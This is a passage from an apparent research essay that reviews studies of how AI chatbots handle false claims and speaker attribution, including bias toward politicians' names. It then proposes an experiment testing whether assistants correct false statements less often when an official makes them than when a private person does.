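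Tests of how well assistants correct false claims have given mixed results. In January 2026, the *Quarterly AI False Claim Monitor* (2026) from NewsGuard, a company that rates news sources, tested 11 chatbots on ten false claims in the news and found that the chatbots repeated the claims more than 28% of the time. NewsGuard later worked with the American broadcaster NPR on 30 questions about false narratives that China, Iran and Russia had promoted. NPR's *We tested how AI chatbots would handle foreign propaganda* (2026) concluded that the chatbots did "surprisingly well". Much of the contrast may be due to the different questions. The NPR test is more relevant to officials because governments promoted the falsehoods, but it did not include the same claims from private people for comparison.

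Chatbots can also mistake a fake for an official document. Full Fact, a British fact-checking charity, recorded 39 major errors in the first five months of a trial in which it asked chatbots about false claims online. The chatbots accepted a fake council poster as official, for example. *Reading Today's Headlines Through AI* (2026), from Stanford University's AI research institute HAI, also reported that six chatbots' answers about breaking news became much less reliable when the prompts were imperfect. A voter who pastes in the minister's announcement and asks for directions to the county hall is giving the assistant an imperfect prompt of this kind.

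On X, users often ask xAI's chatbot Grok to check a post. In *Fact-check?* (2026), Renault and colleagues counted about 1.56 million such requests in English to Grok and Perplexity between February and September 2025. They also had three professional fact-checkers rate 188 posts. Grok agreed with a fact-checker 57.9% of the time, almost as often as the fact-checkers agreed with each other (59.3%). Because the fact-checkers disagreed so much, the comparison can't show how often Grok was right. A fair test of assistants needs claims with clear answers, such as where a polling station is.

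Fact-checking studies sometimes tell the model who is speaking. *Large Language Models Require Curated Context for Reliable Political Fact-Checking* (2025) tested models on claims from PolitiFact, an American fact-checking site, and named each claim's "statement originator" in the prompt. Models did better when researchers supplied relevant fact-checks. But each claim kept its real speaker, so if a model made more mistakes on senators' claims than on bloggers', the reason might be that senators make more complicated claims.

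### When only the name changes

Researchers have to attribute the same words to different people to separate the speaker from the claim. Yeste, Greco and colleagues (2026) did this in *Sánchez, Feijóo, or Abascal?* with 1,075 posts by the leaders of Spain's three main parties. They removed names and party labels, then had a small OpenAI model, gpt-oss-20b, react to each post as different citizens. They showed each simulated citizen every post on a topic four times, once with no author and once under each leader's name.

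Naming any leader reduced support for the same text. On a scale from −1 to +1, the names of Pedro Sánchez and Alberto Núñez Feijóo each lowered support by about 0.10, and that of Santiago Abascal, who leads the radical-right party Vox, lowered it by 0.19. Sánchez, a socialist, lost the least support among simulated citizens on the left, and Feijóo, a conservative, lost the least among those on the right. The model clearly reacts to politicians' names, but the researchers had asked it to imitate voters, so it might react less when a user just asks for a translation.

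A model's ratings can also shift without a change in its actions. *Labels, Sources and Routes* (2026) reports that models rated an answer about 0.1 points more reliable on a seven-point scale when the label named the model itself as the source rather than another model, but they corrected every wrong answer under both labels. These sources were AI systems, not officials, but the result is a reason to measure whether an assistant corrects a minister as well as how reliable it rates the minister's claim. Germani and Spitale found that agreement shifted when they changed a speaker's nationality, and those shifts might likewise have little effect on corrections.

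None of these studies tested whether an assistant summarises, translates or checks the same false statement differently when it is attributed to an official rather than a private person, so there is no direct evidence on whether assistants defer to officials, scrutinise them more or treat them like anyone else.

### An experiment with officials' false statements

A small experiment could fill this gap. Researchers would write false sentences about an invented country, such as "Polling stations in the eastern districts have moved to the county hall," and present each one as a post by the interior minister, as a post by a shopkeeper, and with no author. They would ask an assistant to summarise each version, translate it or say whether it is true.

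The sentence must sound natural from either speaker. "I have moved the polling stations" makes no sense from a shopkeeper. Yeste and colleagues had this problem with real posts, 46% of which were implausible under at least one leader's name. The labels also need the same wording and position, so that only the speaker changes. *Authority Bias in Language Models* (2026) offers a template, keeping the wording of a wrong claim fixed and placing the speaker's label before or after the question to test whether position matters. The version with no author is shorter, so the comparison between the minister and the shopkeeper should count most.

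| Request | What to record | Possible sign of deference to the minister |
|---|---|---|
| Summary | Whether it reports a claim or states it as fact, and whether it adds a correction | The minister's claim appears as fact more often |
| Translation | Whether the meaning is intact, and whether a note follows | The minister's words get fewer correcting notes |
| Fact-check | Whether the verdict is right, and how certain it sounds | "True" or "unclear" is more common for the minister |

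Researchers should run the fact-checks both with and without a document that settles the matter, such as the district's list of polling stations. It is reasonable for an assistant without the list to trust the minister more than the shopkeeper, because a minister who runs elections usually knows where people vote. Once the list is in the prompt, the assistant should give both the same verdict. If it still corrects the shopkeeper more often, it is giving the minister's office too much weight.

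The set should also include some true sentences, because otherwise an assistant that called everything false or distrusted all politicians would look perfect. Adding insults like the minister's would test whether assistants soften an official's language more than a private person's when translating. Human or model graders should not know which speaker the prompt named, since the label could influence them too. In summaries that mention the speaker, researchers could replace "the minister" and "the shopkeeper" with the same neutral word before grading.

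Using an invented minister isolates the effect of holding office. Real politicians also have parties and reputations, so a second version could name real leaders from rival parties, along with private people. Researchers would first have to check that the model recognizes the leaders, as Yeste and colleagues did by asking it about each one 20 times.

If an assistant corrects the shopkeeper 90% of the time and the minister 80% of the time, researchers would need about 200 sentences for each speaker to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference, by the usual calculation for independent samples. Using the same sentences for both speakers should reduce that number. Repeating sentences can't replace adding new ones, because five answers about one polling station are little evidence of how the assistant handles other claims.

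With 200 false sentences, three attributions, three requests and five repetitions, each model would produce 9,000 responses. If each request used 500 tokens (words or parts of words), the input would total 4.5 million tokens, about a quarter of one AI Watchman round. A full round cost about $55 for GPT-4.1, though newer models and web search could cost more. Researchers should still run part of the test in the finished chatbots with search turned on, because a voter would paste the minister's post there.
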